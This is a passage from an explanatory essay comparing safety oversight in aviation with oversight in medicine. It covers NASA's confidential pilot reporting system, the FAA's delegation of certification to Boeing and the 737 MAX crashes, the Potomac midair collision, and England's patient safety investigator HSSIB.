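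ICAO can't close an airline or dismiss a regulator, but other countries can act on what they learn. The FAA runs its own assessments of foreign authorities, and in May 2021 it downgraded Mexico's aviation authority. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add new ones until the FAA restored the rating in September 2023. Mexico therefore had a strong commercial reason to improve its inspectors, whereas no American hospital has lost business because another country disapproved of its state licensing board.

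### Why pilots confess to NASA

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, through cloud. A controller cleared it for the approach, and the crew took this to mean they could descend to 1,800 feet. That altitude was safe only closer to the airport, and the aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people on board died, according to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975).

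Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), an article in NASA's newsletter CALLBACK, United had just started an internal programme that encouraged crews to report safety problems anonymously, and the pilots used it to report the incident. United warned its other pilots and notified the FAA, but nobody had a reliable way to warn pilots at other airlines.

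According to the accident report excerpted in US Deadly Events' *TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA*, the US Air Force and TWA itself had also warned the FAA that pilots might misread the words "cleared for the approach". United's internal review had worked well for United, but as at Bristol, the people who knew about the danger couldn't remove it.

In the spring of 1975 the FAA set up a national reporting programme in which pilots would describe their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA admitted that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program", as quoted in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* by AOPA, the private pilots' association. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had expertise in aviation and no power over pilots, to take over. NASA has run the programme, the Aviation Safety Reporting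 System (ASRS), since April 1976, and the FAA pays for it.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how anyone involved in aviation can send a safety report to NASA. NASA stamps the time on the strip of the form that has the sender's name and contact details, then returns the strip without keeping a copy. Analysts remove anything else that could identify the people involved. They pass urgent hazards to the FAA and others, and put many reports in a public database. The FAA has promised not to ask for names and can't use the reports to punish anyone, with exceptions for crimes and accidents.

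Reporting also gives a pilot limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, such as a controller, it can still investigate and put a finding on the pilot's record. But it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence if four conditions hold:

1. The violation was accidental.
2. It involved no crime or accident, and didn't suggest that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
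3. The FAA hadn't found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
4. The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

NASA forwards reports about crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. A pilot can therefore safely report a near miss but not an accident, which is investigated separately. Hospital practice is nearly the reverse. The law protects what doctors say to colleagues after a death, while a slip that did no harm often goes unmentioned.

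By April 2026 the system had received over 2.3 million reports and sent more than 8,150 alerts, according to CALLBACK (2026). It now usually gets more than 10,000 reports a month. Its analysts contributed to the 1981 rule against unnecessary cockpit conversation during critical stages of a flight.

These numbers are a poor measure of how often errors happen, because pilots choose what to report and have an extra reason to file when they suspect that the FAA saw the mistake. Mechanics sent in only 260 of the 8,846 reports NASA received in February 2026, but that does not mean they make few mistakes. The system is good at discovering that a hazard exists, but the FAA and the airlines have to address it.

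### How often airliners crash

In its 2025 safety report, ICAO counted 95 accidents on scheduled commercial flights worldwide in 2024, or 2.56 per million departures, up from 1.87 in 2023. Many of these involved injuries from turbulence or damage on the runway. Ten were fatal, about one for every 3.7 million departures, and killed 296 people. IATA, the airlines' trade association, uses a narrower definition and put the overall accident rate for 2024 at 1.13 per million flights.

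The annual death toll can jump because one crash can kill hundreds. In June 2025 an Air India crash in Ahmedabad killed 260 people, nearly as many as died in all of 2024. For almost sixteen years before January 2025, no major or regional American airline had a crash that killed more than one passenger.

Crashes are so rare that regulators can't use them to find a dangerous airline. An airline with 1,000 flights a day and an average level of risk would expect about one fatal accident in ten years. An airline with double that risk would expect two, but would still have about a 14 percent chance of having none in that time, compared with about 37 percent for the average airline. Counting crashes would work even less well than counting deaths among a surgeon's patients, so airlines and regulators look for smaller failures through tests, recorders and reports.

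The low accident rate doesn't show how much these checks contribute to safety, because engines, navigation and collision warnings have also improved enormously. Researchers can't randomly assign some airlines to go without inspectors, so the evidence for each check comes mostly from the hazards it has uncovered and the disasters that followed when it failed.

### When Boeing checked Boeing

The FAA also has to approve the design of every airliner, and it leaves much of this work to the manufacturer. Under an arrangement called delegation, some of the manufacturer's engineers examine designs and test results on the FAA's behalf while the company still pays them. At the time of the 737 MAX disasters, Boeing had around 1,500 such people, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. The FAA could keep any decision for itself, but it tended to delegate more as a project went on.

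Delegating decisions to the manufacturer can be reasonable, because a modern airliner has millions of parts and the people who understand them best often work there. Arrow's argument that outsiders may struggle to judge expert work in medicine applies here too. But the regulator has to know enough to recognise which decisions it shouldn't delegate.

The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically. At first MCAS was designed to act only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, after two kinds of sensor had detected them. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, let it move the tail about four times as far, and left it depending on a single sensor that measured the angle of the aircraft to the oncoming air.

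This version passed for several reasons:

- Boeing's safety assessment assumed that if MCAS went wrong, pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. On that assumption a failure wasn't catastrophic, so Boeing could justify relying on one sensor.
- Boeing told regulators that a similar system had already worked well on a military tanker, the KC-46. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, point out that the system on the MAX had important differences, which nobody explained to pilots. The tanker's version, for instance, compared readings from more than one sensor.
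- Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who decided on training agreed, without knowing how much more powerful the software had become.
- The FAA let Boeing's own delegated staff approve the safety assessment that covered MCAS.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft hit the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

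In December 2018, between the two MAX crashes, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying because it had warned pilots how to respond to the fault and expected Boeing to change the software. This failure can't be blamed on delegation, because the FAA had done the analysis itself.

An international panel of regulators concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, which made it hard for anyone there to understand the whole system. In 2020, a committee of the House of Representatives blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. It also published a 2016 survey of Boeing's delegated staff, in which 39 percent of respondents had perceived potential "undue pressure" in their work for the FAA and 29 percent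 worried about what would happen if they reported it. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury acquitted one of them in 2022.

Kroll and colleagues attribute the suppression of safety work on MCAS to business pressure. That is a fair reading, but some of Boeing's engineers may have trusted a long-standing industry assumption about pilots. An independent examiner is useful in either case, as long as they can examine the whole design.

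### What Congress changed

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. The FAA must now approve each person who does delegated work and assign them an FAA adviser, so that they have somebody outside the company to talk to. A company can be fined if one of its managers interferes with them. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and later changes to them. Before the FAA delegates decisions on a critical new feature, it must review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. The Act also gave manufacturers' employees whistleblower protection and required the FAA to mandate safety management systems for manufacturers, which it did in 2024.

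These changes closely match what went wrong with MCAS, but people still had to use them. In February 2024 an expert panel set up by the Act reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other employees over safety, and found that managers still had opportunities to retaliate against the delegated staff. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of a new 737 MAX in flight over Oregon because factory workers hadn't refitted four bolts. This was an error in manufacturing, which the FAA supervises as well as design. The FAA stopped Boeing from increasing production until the agency was satisfied with the quality.

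The FAA has since returned some authority to Boeing. Each new aircraft needs a certificate of airworthiness before delivery, and the FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing these for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's overall delegated authority for three years instead of the usual five. From late September 2025 it let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some 737s and 787s again, with FAA inspectors and Boeing staff taking alternate weeks. The FAA can therefore compare the two groups' work and look for faults that its inspectors find but Boeing's staff miss.

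### The helicopter route in Washington

The FAA oversees part of its own work as well as other organisations. Its Air Traffic Organization employs most of America's air traffic controllers, and another FAA office oversees that branch. This is the part of American aviation most like a hospital that judges its own doctors.

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines jet collided over the Potomac River as the jet was about to land at Reagan National Airport. All 67 people aboard both aircraft died. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) calls the collision the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001. The helicopter pilot was on an annual evaluation flight, with an instructor on board.

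The helicopter was following a route the FAA had drawn along the river, beneath the path of aircraft landing on one of the runways. According to the NTSB, a helicopter flying over the eastern bank at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would have passed only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal descent. The collision happened at about 278 feet, and the Army had not made sure that its pilots understood how inaccurate their altimeters could be.

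Records of close encounters had been accumulating for years. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically 15,214 times, or about 390 times a month. Most of these weren't near misses. Pilots may pass that close if they can see each other, and it's impossible to tell from the count whether they could. But 85 times they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically, which is much harder to dismiss. Pilots had also filed 85 reports of close calls with helicopters there between February 2020 and October 2024.

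After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area in 2013, a group of controllers at the airport proposed moving or abolishing the route. They raised the proposal again in later years, and members recalled that senior managers never explained why they didn't adopt it. The group also asked the FAA to mark the dangerous spots on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because "hotspots" was a term for places on the ground. The FAA's rules required it to review such charts every year, but it could not produce a record of any review for Washington.

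Each organisation's internal checks missed the hazard in a different way. PSA had a safety management system and shared its flight data, but it couldn't see the FAA's radar records of how close aircraft came to one another. The Army didn't monitor its helicopters' flight data, and the brigade's pilots had filed no hazard reports in the year before the crash. An automated FAA system flagged 874 encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but FAA reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule and classified none of the encounters as a near collision.

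One common measure made Reagan National look safer than average. Airliners carry a system that orders the pilot to climb or descend if a collision seems imminent. Pilots received these orders on 13.9 of every 10,000 flights near the airport, compared with 21.7 nationally. But the system doesn't give them below about 900 feet, because a sudden manoeuvre so close to the ground could itself be dangerous. The aircraft collided below that height, where the measure could not detect the risk.

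The NTSB listed the FAA's placement of the route first among the causes, along with the agency's failure to review the route and act on recommendations. Other causes included the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet and the heavy workload in the control tower. The controllers had repeatedly pointed to this hazard, although hindsight makes it easier to pick out from the thousands in the FAA's files. Some FAA staff told investigators they feared retaliation for raising safety concerns.

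Six weeks after the crash, the FAA removed that section of the route from its charts. The NTSB recommended that the FAA adopt an objective definition of a dangerously close encounter and publish a database of these encounters, so that airlines and other outsiders could look for patterns too. The NTSB also asked the Department of Transportation's inspector general to audit how the Air Traffic Organization manages safety.

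### Aviation under the four tests

Few of aviation's checks pass all four tests for an external audit.

| | Independent? | Routine? | Looks at actual work? | Can compel change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot checks | Partly, since most examiners work for the airline | Yes | Yes, on a real flight and in a simulator | Yes, a pilot who fails can't fly |
| FAA surveillance of airlines | Yes, though inspectors can get too close | Yes | Yes | Yes |
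| Safety management systems | No, but the FAA inspects them | Yes | Yes | Only if the airline's managers act |
| Flight data monitoring | No | Yes | Yes, on most flights | Only if the airline's managers act |
| NASA reporting | Yes | No, it relies on volunteers | Only through the reporter's account | No |
| ICAO audits | Yes | Yes, at uneven intervals | Mostly the regulator's systems | Not directly |
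| Delegated certification | Partly, since the company pays the examiners | Yes, for every new design | Yes | Yes, the FAA can refuse approval |
| FAA oversight of air traffic control | Partly, since both belong to the FAA | Yes, on paper | Yes | Yes |

FAA surveillance of airlines comes closest to passing all four. Elsewhere insiders do most of the checking, so aviation isn't a simple example of an industry policed by outsiders. It differs from medicine mainly in what insiders must do. They must test every pilot on a schedule, to a standard the regulator wrote, and a failed test automatically stops the pilot from flying passengers. In a hospital's ongoing evaluation of its doctors, each department chooses its own measures, and a bad result doesn't automatically stop anyone from practising.

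Under the captain's rules, the surgeon whose gallbladder patient died would have had a colleague watch an ordinary operation every year, and would have handled a simulated haemorrhage or damaged bile duct at least once a year. The colleague would probably work at the same hospital, but would need government approval to examine anyone and would have to give some of the tests in front of an observer. The surgeon would have had to pass these checks before the patient died, and would have to pass them again the next year even if every patient did well.

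## Who investigates when an aircraft crashes or a patient dies?

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the NTSB runs the investigation, not the airline or the FAA. The NTSB doesn't license pilots, approve aircraft or direct air traffic, so it has no such decisions of its own to defend. The hospital that treated the gallbladder patient would normally lead the investigation into the patient's death.

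### After a crash

Most countries investigate crashes under Annex 13, a set of international rules that ICAO maintains. The country where the aircraft came down leads the work, and the countries where it was designed, built, registered and operated can each send a representative. The investigators should be independent of the aviation regulator, and their only purpose is to prevent more accidents. The courts decide who was to blame or who should pay.

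In 1975 Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA. The NTSB has only a few hundred employees and can't keep an expert on every engine and cockpit display, so it invites organisations that have the expertise, such as the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union, to join the investigation as "parties". The FAA always takes part. No party can send lawyers or insurers. The parties' engineers help to examine the wreckage and establish the facts, but the NTSB's staff write the analysis and its board members vote on the cause.

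Boeing can help investigate a crash of one of its own aircraft, which carries some of the same risk as letting its staff approve its designs. The National Transportation Safety Board can punish participants that break its rules. In June 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to information from the investigation into a panel that blew out of a Boeing jet over Oregon, after a company executive discussed the investigation with reporters.

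Aircraft carry one recorder that logs their movements and another that logs the sounds in the cockpit, so investigators don't have to rely on what the crew remember or are willing to admit. The sound recording can be lost, as it was on the Oregon flight, where the recorder kept only the latest two hours and nobody stopped it before it recorded over the accident. Hospitals have monitors and electronic records, but very few operating theatres record what people say and do.

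The NTSB publishes its report, along with much of the evidence and often transcripts of interviews. In a suit for damages, a victim's family can't use the board's conclusions as evidence, though they can use many of the facts its staff collected. The NTSB can't order anyone to follow its recommendations. The Department of Transportation has 90 days to say whether it will adopt the ones it receives, and the FAA can then make a repair compulsory for every airline that flies the aircraft. But the FAA sometimes fails to act, as it did before the collision over the Potomac.

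### After a death in hospital

Hospitals usually investigate through root cause analysis, a structured attempt to find out why something went wrong. The Joint Commission expects one within 45 working days of a death or serious injury that the patient's illness doesn't explain. A small team, usually led by someone from the hospital's safety department, interviews the staff involved, builds a timeline, and keeps asking why each event happened. If the night nurse couldn't reach a senior surgeon, for instance, the team might find that the rota listed someone who was already operating.

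The team then has to propose a remedy, which is often the weakest part of the investigation. The hospital could remind nurses to call for help sooner, which costs almost nothing but depends on a tired nurse remembering at three in the morning. Or it could have the paging system try the next surgeon automatically. Safety specialists consider the second kind of remedy much stronger, but it requires money and another department's cooperation, and the team may not have the authority to secure either.

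Ted Baker, who chairs England's health safety investigation body, complains in *Building a safer future for patients* (Baker, 2026) that too many hospital investigations find that somebody broke a procedure and then recommend retraining, a new policy or a reminder. He has an interest in promoting his own organisation's methods, but evidence from one American institution supports him. Kellogg and colleagues (2017) reviewed 302 root cause analyses conducted there over eight years. Training was the most common remedy, and several kinds of accident happened again despite repeated investigations.

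American hospitals can usually keep their analyses of patient deaths secret under peer-review laws and a 2005 federal law. If a faulty rota contributes to a death at one hospital, another hospital with the same rota may never hear about it, whereas an airline can read the NTSB's report on a competitor's crash.

### Thirty-three emergencies in childbirth

In *Towards optimising local reviews of severe incidents in maternity care* (2016), Shah, Kemp and colleagues tested whether outsiders would find more than the hospital's own staff in six English maternity units. They chose 33 women at random from those who had suffered life-threatening complications, mostly severe bleeding, and obtained each woman's records and the unit's review of her care.

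The units' own rules required a review in all 33 cases. Five were not reviewed, because the person responsible saw nothing to learn or the staff had no time. The other 28 were reviewed in different ways. Eleven reviews produced a formal report, and only four of these used root cause analysis. In 12 cases a group discussed the case and somebody noted the outcome in a spreadsheet, and in five the review was a timeline with brief comments. Fourteen reviews included a plan of action, but only three recommended checking later whether practice had changed.

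Five outsiders then assessed each woman's care from her anonymised records: two obstetricians, two anaesthetists and a midwife, all from other regions.

| What the reviewers noted | Local reviews (28) | External reviews (33) |
|---|---|---|
| Some good care | 18 | 33 |
| National guidelines or good practice not followed | 11 | 24 |
| Delay in diagnosis | 5 | 22 |
| Medication error | 2 | 11 |
| A different clinical approach to consider | 0 | 16 |
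| Supervisory action for an individual | 4 | 0 |

The outsiders thought better care might have changed the outcome for 11 of the women. The local reviews had identified those improvements in only four of these cases. In one of the 33 cases, a woman's uterus had turned inside out after the birth. Her unit decided that staff had done everything properly and wrote no formal report. The outsiders found that nobody had planned her pain relief adequately, that this had delayed the birth, and that staff had almost certainly mishandled the delivery of the placenta.

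The outside reviewers were not simply harsher, since they found good care in every case and never recommended action against an individual, whereas four of the local reviews did. Outside reviewers who had also reviewed cases in their own units told Shah and colleagues that it was hard not to be influenced there by the people involved.

In seven cases, however, the local staff noted circumstances such as two emergencies at once or too little room to resuscitate the patient. The outsiders, who had only the records, noted none. This supports the argument that colleagues understand the setting in which a mistake happened. An NTSB team learns about the setting by going to the scene and bringing the airline's own people into the investigation.

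The study can't show that independence made the difference. Each external review had five trained people who together spent about 15 hours on the case and used a standard form, while four of the local reviews were done by one midwife working alone. The larger team ought to find more, and a unit that gave its own staff the same time and training might do nearly as well. The outsiders may also have been wrong, since reviewers of the same chart often disagree, and nobody tested whether their extra findings made later births safer. Still, the external reviews cost only about £2,100 a case, so a hospital could afford them for its worst incidents.

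English hospitals work under a newer national framework, which Bevan Brittan's *PSIRF the road to more consistent implementation* describes as compulsory for NHS services. Hospitals still investigate themselves under this framework, but they are meant to look for faults in the system and avoid blaming individuals.

### England copies the crash investigators

England has made the most ambitious attempt to give medicine something like the NTSB. Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary, set up the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch in 2017. He told a committee of MPs in 2026, in evidence published by the UK Parliament, that he had been thinking of Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch and of how much better the travel industry seemed at learning from mistakes.

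At first the new investigator was part of the NHS. In October 2023 it became a separate public body under its own legislation, renamed the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB). It can enter premises and demand documents. It also offers witnesses a "safe space", legal protection that keeps what they tell investigators from being used to punish them. An employer can't obtain a nurse's account and sack the nurse for it, and a regulator that wants the material has to persuade the High Court. Investigators have procedures for alerting the authorities if they find something criminal or a serious regulatory concern.

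HSSIB keeps more confidential than American crash investigators do. The NTSB often publishes its interviews, while HSSIB doesn't even name the hospitals in its reports. Its interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, justified this to MPs on 16 June by saying that NHS staff work in a "culture of fear" and that some lose their jobs for raising concerns (TheyWorkForYou, *Examination of Witness*, 2026). Anonymity may well help investigators get a truer account, but patients who read a report can't tell whether it is about their local hospital.

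Crash investigators look into every major accident, while HSSIB picks problems it thinks hospitals across the country share and leaves individual deaths for the hospital to investigate. In the year to March 2026 it published 16 reports containing 20 recommendations (HSSIB, 2026). The gallbladder patient's family would therefore be very unlikely to get an HSSIB investigation.

HSSIB's recommendations go to national organisations such as the NHS's central management and the medical royal colleges. They have to reply, but HSSIB can't make them act. Hunt called the results "mixed". He thought the safe space worked well, but he found some early reports "a bit woolly" and thought the biggest failure was how little happened afterwards. He said an airline would replace a suspect screw immediately. The history of the Potomac helicopter route suggests that aviation doesn't always act so quickly, but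 the FAA can at least order airlines to replace the screw.

### The plan to put the investigator inside the regulator

In July 2025 Penny Dash, a doctor and NHS leader, published a government-commissioned review of patient safety. She recommended moving HSSIB's work into the CQC, England's hospital regulator. The government accepted the recommendation and included it in a Health Bill the following year.

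The government mainly argued that too many organisations were doing overlapping work. In a July 2026 Commons debate, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Patient Safety Review* (2026), a health minister said that about 40 public bodies had a formal role in quality and safety and that patients had more than 70 ways to raise a concern. Hospitals were receiving more recommendations than they could act on. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026), a fact sheet published in May, argued that recommendations would carry more weight if they came from the regulator, and that the CQC could learn from HSSIB's methods. The transfer would wait until the CQC had recovered from its own failings.

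There was a clutter of recommendations, but HSSIB had added little to it. Bernard Jenkin, the MP whose committee first proposed the investigator, pointed out in the same debate that about 30 public inquiries had produced about 1,400 recommendations, while HSSIB had produced 56. None of those 56 went to an individual hospital. This also weakens the claim about extra weight, because the CQC regulates hospitals and other providers and has no power over most of the national bodies that HSSIB was trying to persuade.

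Opponents worried more about independence. Benneyworth told MPs that a branch of the CQC would find it very difficult to criticise the CQC's own inspections. At Bristol, the organisations that should have been watching the heart unit were part of the problem, which shows why somebody needs to be able to criticise the overseers. In the committee debate on this part of the bill, transcribed in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 59* (2026), the opposition's Caroline Johnson quoted the government's own assessment, which expected ministers to choose the topics of "the vast majority" of investigations. Ministers had seldom used that power until then.

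The safe space for evidence would have been even harder to preserve inside a regulator. The government promised that investigators would keep protected evidence from the rest of the CQC, but Benneyworth thought the bill's wording could let anyone who worked at the CQC see it. Under the bill, a "responsible person" would decide when to release protected material, and the minister said this would probably be the CQC's chief executive. In that case, a nurse deciding whether to talk to investigators would have had to trust the chief executive not to share the information with the rest of the CQC.

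In written evidence quoted in Healthcare Management's *CQC warns HSSIB merger risks 'conflict of interest'*, the CQC also warned that its investigators would know about dangers to patients while its inspectors, unaware of them, couldn't act. Its board would be accountable for work it couldn't fully see, and the two halves of the organisation might even meet in court, one demanding evidence and the other refusing to release it. The CQC's warning is more persuasive than that of HSSIB's leaders because they were defending their own organisation, while the CQC was arguing against an expansion of its powers, though it may also have wanted to avoid a difficult new job while it was rebuilding.

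The one partial precedent was a programme investigating deaths and injuries in childbirth, which the original investigator had run without a safe space and which moved to the CQC in 2023. Jenkin told MPs that a recent review of maternity care had found that families didn't trust the programme's investigations. This doesn't prove that the CQC caused the distrust, since families may have distrusted the programme anyway, and it works differently from HSSIB. But the government could not easily cite the move as a success.

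In October 2026 the government gave up the plan, as Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026) reported. On 22 October the Department of Health and Social Care revised its fact sheet to say that the legislation would preserve HSSIB's current status. The bill is not yet law. UK Parliament's *Health Bill* (2026), the official record of its progress, showed it in the House of Lords as of 26 November, with lists of committee amendments published as late as 24 November. HSSIB therefore seems safe for now, though its budget is still small and it still has no enforcement powers.

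### The American proposal

The United States has no equivalent of HSSIB. In December 2022 Nanette Barragán, a Democratic congresswoman from California, introduced a bill to create a National Patient Safety Board. She introduced another in March 2024 with Michael Burgess, a Republican congressman and obstetrician. Neither bill became law, and each lapsed when that Congress ended.

The board was meant to look for patterns in data that hospitals and agencies already collect, study common kinds of harm and recommend ways to prevent them, without punishing anyone. Despite its name, it would have worked more like the system American airlines use to pool their flight data than like the NTSB. This approach may suit hospitals better than sending investigators to every death, since injuries from care are so much more common than crashes. But the board would have depended on data that hospitals record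 very incompletely.

### Has it made patients safer?

HSSIB's best-known success concerns aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery that can kill within hours and is easy to mistake for something less serious. After HSSIB's predecessor investigated the death of a 50-year-old man, the royal colleges for emergency doctors and radiologists issued their first joint guidance on diagnosing the condition. "Aortic pain" also became a category in a system many emergency departments use to decide who needs a doctor first. Baker reports that emergency aortic operations rose by 82 percent over ten years, or more than 300 extra patients a year.

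Those figures imply that operations rose from roughly 370 a year to 670. Benneyworth told MPs that the recommendation had been shown to save 300 lives a year, but the data support a much weaker claim, partly because some patients die despite surgery. The ten years also began before the investigator had published anything, and probably before it existed, so it can't have caused the whole increase. Patients' families and doctors were campaigning for better diagnosis at the same time, and Baker, who is more careful, gives them part of the credit. The investigation quite likely saved some lives, but nobody has separated its effect from that of other people's work.

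HSSIB tracked another recommendation more closely. After it investigated how hospitals detect jaundice in newborn babies, national guidance changed, and at least one NHS trust set up its laboratory to check for the condition automatically. The laboratory found abnormal results in 72 babies before a doctor or nurse had asked for a jaundice test. This is better evidence because it shows that a recommendation affected patients' care. It doesn't show how many of the 72 would otherwise have been harmed, since staff might have noticed the jaundice in time.

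Of the 56 recommendations HSSIB had made since April 2024, 45 were still being put into practice in August 2026. Baker acknowledges that it is hard to attribute improvements to HSSIB and wants it to evaluate its effects as rigorously as it investigates accidents.

Supporters also point to investigators abroad and in other industries, but their examples can't show what those investigators contributed. Benneyworth cited Finland and Norway, which have similar investigators and good results for patients, but both are rich countries with strong health systems. Jenkin cited Britain's railways, which have become safer since they got their own accident investigator after a crash near Paddington station in 1999, but trains and signalling also improved over the same period.

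HSSIB is cheap to run. Jenkin put its cost at £6.3 million a year, compared with £3.6 billion for clinical negligence in the NHS. It would save more than it costs if it prevented one five-hundredth of those negligence costs. Its eight investigations into mental health care had cost a total of £850,000, while a single public inquiry into the same kind of deaths in Essex was expected to cost more than £5 million.

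No one has yet shown that it does. Researchers could find out by comparing hospitals that adopt a recommendation early with similar hospitals that adopt it later. For jaundice, they would count the babies with brain damage or other serious complications before and after each laboratory made the change. Such injuries are rare, so they would need to cover many hospitals and include the babies whose jaundice nobody reported.

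## Is medicine enough like aviation for the comparison to hold?

People who want hospitals to copy airlines usually start with aviation's safety record. Kapur, Parand and colleagues (2015), in *Aviation and healthcare*, note that yearly deaths in airliner crashes fell from about 450 to 250 over two decades, while flying hours doubled. They argue that doctors and pilots have the same mental limits, and that anyone can forget a step, get distracted before carrying it out, or do it wrongly. Major airlines employ teams of psychologists to plan for such lapses, but few British hospitals do.

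Niall Downey, a heart surgeon who became an Aer Lingus captain, makes a similar case in Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare wants to fly as high as the aviation industry. Can it?* He thinks airlines improved because they stopped punishing people for small errors, and that hospitals want the same results without the upheaval. Downey also runs a company that sells aviation's methods to hospitals.

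Rogers (2011), an anaesthetist and flying instructor, disagrees in *Have we gone too far in translating ideas from aviation to patient*. He finds it "dubious" to compare giving an anaesthetic to flying an aircraft, because patients vary far more than aircraft do and doctors often have to work out what is wrong. Gaba (2011), a doctor and private pilot, takes the other side in the same journal. He separates comparisons of how people work, such as how they handle fatigue and emergencies, from comparisons of how the two industries are organised.

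Most of Rogers's objections are to copying pilots' working habits. A surgeon could accept those objections, stop using checklists, and still agree that an outsider should sometimes observe operations.

### What the differences mean for an audit

Airline passengers are healthy when they board, so any death on a flight needs explaining, whereas hospital patients often die despite excellent care. That is a good reason not to rank surgeons by their patients' deaths. But regulators assess pilots by having examiners watch them fly, not by counting their crashes, and examiners could watch surgeons operate too.

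Rogers makes the more awkward point that a pilot doesn't take off if the weather is too bad, whereas a surgeon may have to operate on someone who will probably die. Surgeons who expect auditors to punish them for bad outcomes may turn such patients away, as critics said happened in New York. An auditor would therefore have to look at the decision to operate as well as the operation, and at some of the patients the surgeon refused.

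Unlike surgeons, pilots also share the danger. *Another Look at Aviation as a Healthcare Model* (Hyman) lists this among the differences between the two industries. If fear of dying makes pilots careful, they should need less supervision than surgeons, yet they get more. This strengthens the argument for checking surgeons. But it also suggests that hospitals would gain less from aviation's checks than airlines seem to have gained, because some of aviation's safety may come from pilots' fear of dying.

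A plane crash is on the news within the hour, but hospital deaths happen one at a time, often to patients whose families half expected them to die, and doctors can sincerely attribute the deaths to the illness. Outsiders who wait for a scandal may wait years, as they did at Bristol. Medicine therefore needs scheduled checks more than aviation does.

The best objection to the comparison is that medical work is less standardized. An airline pilot flies one or two types of aircraft with one other pilot, whose role the airline has defined exactly. In an operating theatre, more people come and go, and the patient may turn out to have a different disease than the one diagnosed. An examiner needs a standard to judge against, but doctors reading the same chart often disagree about whether the care was good.

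But experts may agree more about what they can see. In *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2013), Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues asked 20 weight-loss surgeons in Michigan to each submit one video of themselves operating. At least ten other surgeons rated each video without knowing whose it was. Among patients of the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons, 14.5 percent had complications, compared with 5.2 percent for the highest-rated quarter. The study was small and the surgeons chose their own videos, but it suggests that surgeons can recognise poor surgery without knowing who performed it or waiting for patients to be hurt.

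Medical work also varies widely in how standardised it is. Gaba thinks the comparison works best in fields such as anaesthesia, surgery and intensive care, where patients' conditions change quickly and staff rely on machines. It probably works worst in psychiatry or general practice. Some hospitals are standardising more of their work. Becker's Hospital Review reports that doctors at Yale wrote step-by-step plans for hundreds of conditions, which staff open about 30,000 times a month. An outsider could check whether a doctor had followed such a plan or had a good reason not to.

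Medicine also has many more people to examine. The United States has about a million licensed doctors and roughly 100,000 airline pilots. If an outside examiner spent one day a year with each doctor, and each examiner worked 220 days a year, the country would need about 4,500 examiners. That would be expensive but not absurd. The FAA has too few inspectors to do all the testing, so it approves airline pilots to do most of it. A medical regulator could do the same with practising doctors.

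Money and lawsuits cause more trouble for the comparison. After a crash, families usually sue the airline or the manufacturer, while a patient's family may sue the surgeon by name, so surgeons have more reason than pilots do to fear a written criticism. An airline that grounds a captain can assign another, but a hospital that suspends a busy surgeon may lose the income from every operation that surgeon would have done. Somebody who doesn't depend on that income should decide what happens after a surgeon fails a check.

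### How many airliners a day?

Campaigners often express hospital deaths as plane crashes. Kapur and colleagues put preventable deaths in the United States at 200,000 a year, which they equated to "almost three fatal airline crashes per day". In July, HealthDay (2026) repeated the figure as a high estimate in an interview with the head of a foundation that wants hospitals to imitate airlines.

Becker's Hospital Review quotes a medical executive as saying that 460 planes would crash every day if airlines made as many mistakes as hospitals. The executive seems to have applied a rate of medical mistakes to the number of daily flights, as though every mistake were a crash. The figure can't be a count of deaths, because 460 crashes a day with 150 people on each plane would kill 25 million people a year, about eight times the number of Americans who die of all causes.

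Most high estimates of preventable deaths rest on record reviews, like HHS OIG's, that were designed to count injuries from care and also noted which of the harmed patients died. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000) applied the results of two such studies to the 33.6 million admissions to American hospitals in 1997, and estimated that medical errors caused 44,000 to 98,000 deaths a year. In 2016, Makary and Daniel's *Medical error* averaged four later estimates to get 251,454 deaths a year, and called medical error the country's third leading cause of death.

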